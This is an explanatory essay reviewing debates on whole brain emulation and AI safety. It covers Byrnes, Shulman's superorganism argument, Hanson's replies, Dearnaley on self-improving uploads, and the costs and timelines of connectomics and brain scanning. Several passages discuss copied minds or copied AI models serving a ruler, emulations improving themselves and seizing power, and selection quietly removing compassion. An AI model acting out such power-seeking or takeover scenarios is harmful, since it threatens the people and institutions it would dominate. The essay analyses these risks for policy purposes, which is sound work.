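This is a better argument for mapping the hypothalamus than for mapping a whole human brain, since a whole map includes the cortex. The argument matters most if future AI learns from a reward function in roughly the way Byrnes thinks people do. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, so he saw brain-like AI as the main thing to prepare for. If trained models transform the world first, it is less clear how a map of human drives would help control them.

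### Delaying AI or learning to control it

The essayist partly accepts the point about connectomics, but says the essay was not mainly about projects that only map the brain. The two sides still disagree about how much delay to give up for a better chance of making AI safe.

The author wants to delay advanced AI for as long as possible, doubts that anyone now alive can solve the safety problem in time, and hopes that people with enhanced intelligence might solve it later. The author therefore thinks even a small acceleration would do more harm than good, and would not, for example, shorten a 30-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of a solution within ten years. Byrnes also wants delay but does not believe it can last forever. He points out that governments have not shut down basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment or engineered plagues, and he doubts they would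 do so for AI. He argues that somebody will have to know how to make AI safe when the delay ends, and that a slow project such as a human connectome has to begin decades before anyone needs the results.

The author and Byrnes also disagree about whether Byrnes's research on drives can work. The author suspects that this research is safe to publish partly because it avoids the hardest question, which is what values are and whether they survive as a mind becomes more intelligent and changes itself. Byrnes replies that people leave the world to the next generation without having answered that question, and that an AI with a good disposition might be enough. The author points out that a new kind of mind would not inherit human nature as children do.

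The author and Byrnes disagree less about timelines than about politics. The author thinks AI that matches people across the board is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, while Byrnes puts the chance of that somewhat below half. The author believes treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AI considerably. Byrnes thinks the broad change in attitudes this would require is extraordinarily unlikely, and he expects researchers to win exemptions by sincerely describing risky work as safety research.

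A funder who sides with the author should avoid funding almost anything that makes the brain's algorithms easier to obtain, while one who sides with Byrnes has to judge each project individually. The author objects that funders have a poor record of making such judgments, because they have paid for harmful work they believed was helpful. Byrnes replies that past mistakes are a reason to examine each argument more carefully rather than reject them all in advance.

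### How much sooner would AI arrive?

Both sides assume that brain research could speed up AI noticeably. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts a number on it, and the number is tiny. An appendix estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI exists would bring that AI forward by about a day. The memo describes the figure as a rough calculation made with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In days, it is

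acceleration = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The time until advanced AI does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of all neuroscience spending in that time.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
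| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Advanced AI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 major ideas in machine learning. The memo finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two: the original concept of a neural network, which it dates to 1958, and convolutional networks (1989), an early design for recognising images. Five others have a weak connection, and the remaining 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By this reckoning, neuroscience contributed at most about 20% over the whole history of the field, perhaps 5% over the past 15 years, and almost nothing in the past five.

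Some of the weak connections may even run from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict rewards, dates from 1988. The finding that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way came nine years later, so it confirmed the method rather than inspiring it. AI is also becoming more useful to neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and simulating their circuits.

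None of this refutes the essay, which accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far and argues that this is because neuroscience has not yet advanced enough to have much worth taking. Both the memo and the essay would predict little borrowing in the past. Better evidence would be whether AI developers start using models of fly and mouse brains as those models improve.

The estimate also assumes that money spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than other spending on relevant neuroscience. The essay denies this, since an emulation project has to target the parts of the brain that make people intelligent. And $100 million would not get anyone close to a human emulation. For a $10 billion programme, the central figures give an acceleration of about 11 weeks, though the effect may not stay proportional to spending at that scale.

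An average can also obscure a small chance of a large effect. The memo considers a case in which AI progress stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea. It assumes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds AI up by five years, which it calls generous. On those figures, $100 million spent on emulation has about a 1 in 750 chance of causing the five-year jump. The average speed-up is only two or three days, but a government worried about catastrophe might care more about the small chance of a five-year jump.

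Even with these corrections, it is hard to conclude from the memo's figures that a modest grant would have a large effect. The essay's argument is much stronger against a huge programme that might produce an emulation.

### What Flourish is trying to do

The essay's main current example of demand for brain algorithms is the company Flourish. Its founder, Thomas Reardon, previously led work on a wristband for Meta that reads signals from the nervous system. In April, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Reardon was seeking money to develop energy-efficient AI. By June the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to a Wired report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

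Flourish says its goal is AI that runs on far less electricity than today's language models do. The company points out that a human brain gets by on roughly a thirtieth of the energy that one server-grade graphics card consumes. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that the company will use connectomics and neuroscience to design new AI architectures and does not plan to make chips. The 2026 essay quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants to collect data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. None of these accounts describes a plan to emulate a person.

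Flourish is therefore evidence that AI developers would use partial results if they could get them. The memo argued that if neuroscience were very valuable to AI, the industry would already be spending far more on it. Investors have now put into this one company between a quarter and half of the memo's estimate of annual world spending on relevant neuroscience. The investors could be wrong about the science, and the company has yet to show that brain data leads to better AI.

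Flourish also makes emulation research matter less, because a company with $500 million may find the dangerous algorithms whether or not anybody tries to copy a person. The essay's author says that a group called Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding, but replies that an especially determined emulation project could still add to the harm. But if a government banned emulation research to prevent that harm, and defined it as an attempt to copy a person, Flourish could carry on.

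## The case that copied human minds would be dangerous in themselves

Some writers think that accurately copying a decent person could still lead to disaster, even if AI developers learned nothing dangerous along the way, because copying changes how minds compete. Biological people take many years to raise a child, which keeps evolution slow. Emulations could multiply almost instantly, so any trait that helped a copy win more computing power would spread fast, even if the original person would have hated it.

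Carl Shulman, who worked with Salamon on the case for developing emulations first, also wrote the best-known version of this warning. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members accept deletion to serve shared aims.

### What deletion makes possible

Shulman points out that people do their best work for only part of the day, because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they need sleep. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that moment, let it finish, and delete it to free the computer for a fresh one. If the work required background knowledge, the employer would have one copy learn it first, then save that copy and use it for the subtasks. Shulman thinks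 this might increase output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour.

That gain happens once, but experiments could keep adding to it. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best to build the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Some improvements would work only on copies of the same person, so rivals couldn't imitate them and a group that started early could build up a lead.

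Deletion would also keep copies loyal. Tests like those Salamon proposed could establish a saved emulation's motives. Its copies would start with the same motives, but experience might change them. Deleting each copy after a short run and starting a fresh one would leave little time for this value drift.

Copies that care about their own survival would try to escape this, so the method needs people who don't mind it. Shulman thinks some such people already exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The survey did not cover deleting one of two coexisting copies, which is a harder case. But a soldier who would die for a country might do so many times over if other copies could carry on with the soldier's life. Employers would not need many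 such people, because they could copy the few they found.

### Why the others would lose

The market argument goes back to Robin Hanson. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who will agree to another copy as long as that copy could earn enough for a life worth living. She need not have savings, since the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest amount that one of them accepts. Hanson later gave the resulting wage in an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*:

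wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay that gets two productive emulations to compete for the job

Competition among many copies pushes an emulation's pay down almost to the cost of its hardware. Shulman adds that a small advantage then decides who survives. Suppose a self-interested emulation does $10 of work in an hour of computing, and a member of a superorganism does $12. The superorganism will keep adding members while an hour of computing costs less than $12, and its demand will push the rent up towards $12. Once the rent passes $10, the self-interested emulation can no longer afford to run. Prices for the work may fall as copies multiply, but the gap between the two remains. Only emulations with other income, such as investments, could keep running despite it.

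A government could forbid these practices, but Shulman expects countries to compete as well. If an emulation economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be far richer and better armed than one that banned them. Countries with bans might then drop them or lose the power to keep them.

In his example of war, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever attacks first completely destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For self-interested individuals, attacking means a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members is no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, because it can replace them once the survivors have built new hardware.

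The example shows how copying could weaken deterrence, but it understates what the attacker would lose. Shulman expects the spoils of war to pay for the new hardware, even though the first strike would have destroyed the enemy. The attacker would also have lost much of its own industry, and a third power might take advantage. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that emulations would have little reason to fear death in war but would still fear the destruction it causes.

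### Permanent tyranny or enforceable treaties

Shulman concludes that a government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of a single saved person and replace them before their loyalties changed. It might also assign a copy to watch each resident. It could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or to impose a totalitarian system that nobody could ever remove. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, but that risk would be much smaller with copies that had been tested and were constantly replaced.

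The hopeful conclusion is that rival superorganisms could make treaties that rivals cannot make now. Countries that distrust each other often refuse inspections because inspectors can also spy. Shulman proposes joint teams with copies from every party, running inside a program whose code all the parties can read. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes. After each inspection, the program would restore them to an earlier saved state, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen. Any member who found a violation could still raise the alarm independently.

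Enough of these agreements could produce a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. Shulman thinks emulations might want one in order to escape ruinous competition among themselves. For example, if an alteration made workers more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competition could force everyone to adopt it. He advises choosing and training the first emulations carefully, so that any singleton they form has reasonably humane values.

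### What competition might remove from minds

Shulman's fear of competition draws on Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which describes two ways evolution could produce an advanced civilisation that contains little worth caring about. Bostrom does not predict either, but thinks nobody has good grounds to rule them out.

In one scenario Bostrom describes, emulations outsource parts of their own minds. An emulation that seldom needs arithmetic rents a module for it, then one for language, and eventually one that makes its personal decisions. More efficient competitors displace emulations that insist on doing everything themselves. The economy might end up full of intelligent machinery, with no conscious being to enjoy its wealth. Bostrom allows that the most efficient unit might turn out to be a whole, roughly human mind, because modules may work well only with the parts they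 developed alongside, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humour, art, friendship and sport partly because enjoying them helped their ancestors to reproduce. For an emulation, these pursuits might waste computing time. Welfare payments could not protect leisure for long if recipients could copy themselves freely, since their numbers could double in days and bankrupt any programme.

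A country could tax the mindless modules and subsidise the minds that people value, but Bostrom argues that countries without such taxes would grow faster. He concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution. He concedes that a singleton might itself become a permanent, worldwide oppressor, so preventing one of Shulman's dangers could bring about the other.

Competition does not always destroy values, though. In a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that human kindness and fairness evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. For this to happen again, agents would need roughly equal power and the ability to remember how others had treated them. Emulations might meet these conditions better than Bostrom's modules. But a copy that lasts an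 hour has no reputation of its own to protect, so its good behaviour would depend on the group that made it.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that emulations would compete fiercely and that many would be short-lived, but he denies that this would lead to superorganisms on the scale of a civilisation. His reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), separates the general claim that evolution favours large groups with shared values from the narrower claim that emulations could easily form such groups.

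Hanson disputes the general claim, observing that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The cells of a body share interests more closely than the members of a species do, and a team is more united than a nation. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that a large mind can easily store anywhere. But values may be intertwined with the rest of a mind, in which case parts that adapt to different circumstances will also develop different values. Finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of effort. Shared values are also neither necessary nor sufficient for good coordination. Even if they became easier to maintain, Hanson says, this would imply only that groups should be somewhat larger than now.

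His objections to the narrower claim are more practical.

- Constantly restarting one saved person would hold back innovation. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.
- Evolution has already made people good at working in loyal teams. Pushing loyalty much further might cost them something else, such as mental agility.
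- Property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. A person could agree before copying that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other groups from stealing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to relations within a group would cost little more.

Hanson expects copies of one well-trained worker to fill whole occupations and to coordinate slightly better as a result, but he sees no reason for this coordination to spread to the whole world.

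The reply works well against the scenario of a single group taking over the entire economy, since an economy needs many kinds of specialist. It works less well against Shulman's police state, because guards and censors don't need to innovate much, and a ruler might accept a less agile force in exchange for one that never rebels. A ruler who controls the computers can also break contracts, so they don't remove the danger either.

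### A society copied from a thousand people

*The Age of Em* describes the society Hanson expects instead. In the *Introduction*, he predicts that competition would leave most emulations as copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. Each person's copies would form a clan, which would be legally liable for its members and would police them to protect its reputation. At any moment, most emulations would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then either end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson sees the choice between ending and retiring as more like deciding whether to remember an afternoon than whether to die.

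In Hanson's scenario, emulations work at least half their waking hours for near-subsistence wages, but they love their jobs and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Biological people can no longer earn a wage, but they live comfortably on investments. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares the fear that emulations will seize everything to a fear that short people will kill all the tall ones. He argues that groups that live and trade together seldom do this, because whoever breaks the rules against one group could be the next victim. He therefore recommends integrating emulations into society and, if necessary, taxing them.

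By the same reasoning, violence is more common between separated groups, and in the book biological people live far from the emulations' cities. They would also be about a thousand times slower than typical emulations, and their safety would depend on emulations continuing to find the old property laws useful. The book covers only a year or two of calendar time, after which Hanson expects something even stranger.

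Bryan Caplan, another economist, doubts that the inhabitants would be so recognisably human. Writing for Econlib (2016), he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If he is right, emulations would rarely rebel on their own, but they would be ideal tools for anyone who wanted to seize power. Hanson thinks emulations would make strong central rule more feasible, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put copies of itself in positions of trust.

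### Selecting for intelligence

The experiments on copies that Shulman describes could also start an intelligence explosion. An emulation, or its owner, would make many copies, alter each at random, test them on difficult problems and repeat with the copies that did best. Nobody would need to understand why a change worked. If the selected copies were better at designing the next round, progress could speed up.

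The tests would measure ability, so selection could gradually remove compassion without anyone noticing. Long gaps between rounds would help by giving each generation time to work out how to protect its values. Another option is to stop once the copies are slightly smarter than people and have them work on safer kinds of AI. But a reckless team would overtake a careful one, so either plan requires strict regulation or a monopoly on the technology. Starting from a human could also make failure worse in one respect, since a mind that lost its compassion might still be cruel and want power.

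The first volunteers may be too incautious to trust with emulation. Early scans would destroy the brain and might well fail, so they would attract people unusually tolerant of risk. Any emulation that then tried to improve itself by altering copies of itself and selecting the best would have to be comfortable creating many psychologically broken ones. Both steps would filter out cautious people. Scanning the brains of people who had themselves frozen at death might avoid the first filter, and Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early emulations could come from this group.

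Like Eth, Hanson thinks brains would be hard to improve, and he expects only a limited set of useful tweaks. Believers in rapid improvement reply that brains are robust, since some people function well after losing an entire hemisphere. But this shows only that many altered copies would still run, not that any would be more capable. Testing would also be slow, because it takes time to find out whether a mind can solve a hard problem. That would give other emulations running at the same speed time to notice the experiment and intervene.

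### Whose values, and how many votes?

Bostrom warns that even a perfect copy could be selfish or cruel, which also matters for politics. Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* (2023) gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who had human values but did not share the interests of Soviet citizens. Most people have a conscience, but they also put themselves and their families first, and societies keep them in check with police and courts built for people of similar abilities.

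Dearnaley fears a race in which each emulation must improve itself or fall under the control of one that has. The winner would rule everyone else, including the other emulations. Dearnaley therefore considers emulation more dangerous than AI unless people first build a trustworthy superintelligence to enforce the law, which reverses Salamon's order. The argument depends heavily on emulations being able to improve themselves enormously, which Hanson doubts.

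Voting would be a problem even if the copied minds were never improved. If every copy had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by paying for enough copies. Dearnaley would give each original person one vote, split among all their copies and the biological original, if still alive. This removes the incentive to make copies for votes, but it would work badly in the economy Hanson describes. Trillions of emulations copied from a thousand people would share a thousand votes, while biological people, who did none of the work, would have billions.

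Hanson also thinks "one em, one vote" would fail, because some emulations would live through centuries while others experienced a few days. He suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring and give the most votes to whoever could afford the most computing power.

### Which dangers also apply to copied AI models

In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, an online discussion of Hanson's reply, Shulman wrote that emulations probably would not come first, and that some of his points also applied without them.

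The points about labour and power apply almost completely to trained models too. Developers already copy and restart these models, and they routinely train different versions and keep the best. A government could staff its police with copies of a trained model without having to find a human volunteer willing to accept deletion. Hanson's objection about innovation is weaker for trained models, because developers can train a single successor on the results of many copies' work, whereas nobody knows how to merge two people's memories.

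His doubts about scale still have supporters. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of one enormous mind that improves itself and absorbs all other thinking. But a government could misuse a million identical guards even if no such mind existed.

Other dangers come from the human original. Only emulation requires people to volunteer for a risky and destructive scan, and those who do would not be a random sample of the population. An emulation would also have the person's ambitions, grudges and fear of death from the start, and a much stronger claim to that person's vote than a trained model would have. A trained model may acquire harmful goals too, but screening volunteers would not prevent that. Rules about whom to scan and how copies share a vote would therefore apply only to emulation, while a limit on filling an army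 with copies of one mind would need to cover both technologies.

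## The case that emulations will come too late to guide AI policy

Salamon and Eth hope that emulations will arrive in time to help with AI, and many of Shulman's warnings matter only if emulations arrive while people still do most of the work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the memo that estimated how little brain research speeds up AI, argues that emulations will arrive after that period. The memo was written by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, according to PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*.

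According to the memo, human emulation is decades away without advanced AI, whereas the author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The memo also claims that emulation would take about a year or more even with advanced AI doing the research, because much of the work is physical and involves brain tissue. By then, governments and companies might already have made the decisions that emulations were supposed to improve.

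The author also doubts that emulations would help much even if they were ready. They would cost far more to run than AI systems that do the same work. Researchers who want to study human values can interview living people, or use language models trained on human writing, without destroying anyone's brain. But the memo does not address whether emulations would have moral status or what harm they might do later, so it argues against relying on emulation rather than against regulating it.

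### How far the science has got

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. A map of a female fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, contains about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 125 million connections. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts its neuron count at 166,700, the highest of any map so far. Because the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, researchers can now follow a signal from the senses through the brain and towards the muscles. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as this map.

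The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons. Its last column gives the most neurons that anyone has recorded at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for several flies | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | Under a million | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
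| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients |

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. Current projects aim to map 2–3% of one.

Mapping is likely to stay ahead of recording, because a dead brain can sit under a microscope for years while a recording needs a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse or a person will therefore have to work out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. The report's plan is to learn how to do this in small animals, where researchers can map the brain and also record its activity. Google's team has released an early version of a dataset that combines the wiring and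 activity of a single larval zebrafish.

Sceptics often point out that scientists have had a worm connectome since 1986 and still cannot faithfully emulate its 302 neurons. Schons replies that worms are hard to record because a crawling worm swings its head and twists its body faster than current software can follow. This explanation is reasonable for the worm, but other species pose their own problems. According to the memo, the most advanced simulation of a whole worm can crawl but cannot learn, because its synapses never change.

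Stanford's digital twin project would not fill these gaps even if it succeeded, because it does not map anybody's synapses.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, emulation briefly seemed to have advanced suddenly. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, then appeared to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly.

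Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team combined parts that researchers had already published. The main brain model comes from a 2024 paper whose lead author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. The model takes its wiring from the fly connectome and treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A second model covers part of the visual system. The body has 87 joints and runs in a physics simulator.

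The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches dust or tastes sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and calculates how activity spreads. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, although a real fly has more than 1,000 of these. Their activity steers separate movement controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The body then moves and its surroundings change before the next loop.

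Eon acknowledges that its model mostly leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It also acknowledges that the team set by hand how strongly some brain signals affect the body, and that the visual activity shown in the video has little influence on what the fly does. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which organised the 2019 workshop on emulation and AI safety, thinks even "upload" is the wrong word for Eon's fruit fly model. Its main objection, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, is that the body's controllers produce the walking and grooming, while the connectome only switches them on. In such a simple environment, even random signals could produce what looks like a fly's behaviour. Eon also did not test whether activity inside the model matched activity inside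 a living fly, which is what separates an emulation from an imitation. The model does not carry the memories of any individual fly either.

Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington tested something close to the first objection. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they attached a model of the roundworm's brain to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that a model works like a fly's brain. A worm's brain might still have failed in Eon's system, because a few hand-chosen links might not compensate for the wrong brain as Brunton's trained network could. A fairer test would be to scramble the wiring in Eon's own model and see whether the fly still found its food.

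Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that fly researchers would not have objected if Eon had claimed only to be the first to connect brain and body models of this kind in a loop. That seems right. The 2024 brain model is better evidence for emulation because it had no body to make it look more impressive. When researchers gave it simulated sugar signals, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to Schons, although they had silenced most of the virtual brain to prevent interference.

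### What a human scan would take

The memo estimates that a scan must resolve details of about 15 nanometres to distinguish individual synapses. Electron microscopes can see much finer detail, but they are slow. The memo calculates that scanning a mouse brain takes 80 microscope-years, or 20 machines running for four years. It describes this scan as already done, but the figures are very close to a 2023 projection, cited by Schons, from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion at current prices.

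Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to 16–24 times its original width, so that synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain particular proteins, which reveals some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. The best current version images 0.001 mm³ of brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, imaging a whole human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million mm³, would take about 890,000 years.

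1. One microscope running all year covers about 1.3 mm³.
2. A human brain would therefore take about 900,000 microscope-years.
3. Faster microscopes already collect images at 56 times the rate, which would bring the total down to about 16,000 microscope-years.

Finishing in one year would take 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion, and 1,000–2,000 full-time workers to prepare the tissue. The world currently makes a few hundred of these microscopes a year, but according to the memo they are simple enough to mass-produce. The memo estimates the total cost at perhaps $4 billion.

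The third step is the doubtful one. The faster microscopes do not yet have the resolution to trace every connection, and the estimate assumes that engineers can combine the microscopes' speed with the best method of preparing tissue. If researchers need to stain for more proteins than they can see in one pass, each extra round adds time and cost. Schons estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome by simply scaling up from the mouse. That is 25 times the $4 billion estimate, so a government should not treat the lower figure as a budget.

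The next step is to turn the images into a wiring diagram. A human scan would produce about 10²¹ bytes, but the memo estimates that a list of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, at 100 bits each, would take up about two petabytes, or two millionths as much. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would need 300 billion hours of checking. AI should help most with this part of the work. Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, has already cut the human checking by a factor of about 80, according to Schons.

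### Why the update rules may be harder

Even a perfect scan would not reveal the update rules, and nobody can observe them directly. Researchers would have to track individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, but the methods with fine enough resolution destroy the tissue. Coarser measurements average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

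The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes instead. Technicians would stimulate each neuron in a controlled way, wait, preserve it, and measure how its molecules had changed. One measurement might cost $30–100, and the total cost depends on how many measurements the rules require.

| Measurements | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
| 1 million | About $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
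| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. Scientists worked out a classic learning rule for one type of synapse from about 100 recordings. But no one has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has hundreds of types. A million measurements might be enough if each type follows its own fixed rules. If the rules also depend on the neuron's surroundings, 100 million might be too few. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently than they do in a brain.

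Computer simulation could replace some of these experiments. A simulation can track every molecule throughout, whereas an experiment gives one measurement at the end. But simulation currently takes an enormous amount of computing. In one study, simulating ten seconds of activity at a single synapse's receiving end took about 2,400 processor-hours, and lasting changes in a synapse take minutes to hours. The memo's author thinks better algorithms could enormously reduce the computing needed, so advanced AI might eventually make simulations cheaper than experiments.

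Builders may need to solve this problem only once. Most of the differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so the same rules, with some adjustment for a person's genes, could work for many emulations. But even slightly wrong rules could change a person's character over time.

Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome of part of the hindbrain with other data. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one specialised circuit, but it shows that connectomes can help researchers understand how a brain changes.

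### Dates for emulation and for AI

Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of emulation, gives the following estimates and calls those for mice and humans optimistic. Each estimate depends on success with the smaller brains in the rows above it.

| First convincing emulation | Cost | Date | If things go worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Within three to eight years | Not given |
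| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost and ten more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost and 20–50 more years |

The human estimate depends on mapping becoming much cheaper. The average cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that it will fall to around $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human connectome alone would cost $86 billion. To map one for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

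The late 2040s date is for emulating a generic human brain, and the memo adds that its synapses would probably be frozen. An emulation that could spend years on AI safety research, as Salamon imagines, would come even later.

Forecasts for advanced AI are much earlier. The memo's author thinks AGI will probably arrive between 2031 and 2036, and by late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human experts by 2028. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. But if AI development continues, AGI would have to arrive more than ten years later than the author expects for human emulation to come first, even if emulation arrives on its optimistic date.

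### Why advanced AI would still need about a year

Advanced AI could design better experiments, trace neurons almost for free and do much of the thinking, but it could not make cells grow instantly. The memo therefore estimates how long emulation would take if AI removed every delay except the physical ones.

| Stage | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and at least two batches are necessary |
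| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | The team must scan a brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks, however many machines are available |

Together, the stages would take 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic estimate is about six months, which would require roughly $10 billion of equipment and success at the first attempt. Its more realistic estimate is over a year. A cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey first, and finding out whether an emulation stays normal over months of experience could take a long time.

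The order matters because scanning destroys the brain. If a team scanned a person and then found it had failed to record an important protein, it could not scan that brain again. A government in a hurry might accept this risk and scan several donated brains during the mouse tests. That could save a few months, but working out the update rules would still take time.

A superintelligence might find a much faster way to scan. The author is sceptical, because any method must extract petabytes of data from deep inside the brain, and no known technique can do this in a living brain without damaging it. X-ray methods avoid slicing, but at their present speed they would take millions of years to scan a human brain. The author admits to not having looked hard for alternatives. The one-year estimate is therefore reasonable for methods that scientists already understand, but it is weak evidence of how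 fast a superintelligence could scan a brain.

### What early funding would be worth in a pause

If AI kept improving during that year, it would far outclass the first emulations. The memo's moratorium scenario therefore assumes that governments halt further AI development worldwide but use the AI they already have to build emulations. Money spent now would help if it made emulations ready just before such a moratorium collapsed.

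The memo models this with three quantities. Let *h* be the chance per month that the moratorium collapses, *T* the number of months needed to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months that early funding saves. The chance that the moratorium lasts for *T* months is exp(−*hT*), and the chance that it collapses in a short period Δ around that time is about Δ*h* for a moratorium that has survived until then. The gain from early funding is therefore

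gain ≈ Δ*h* × exp(−*hT*)

The gain is small if the moratorium is very stable, because emulations would arrive in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it would collapse long before they were ready. The gain is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. The memo sets *T* at 12 months and estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months.

| Chance of collapse per month (*h*) | Average length of moratorium | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
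|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 months | 0.27% |
| 8.3% | 12 months | 0.92% |
| 30% | About 3 months | 0.25% |

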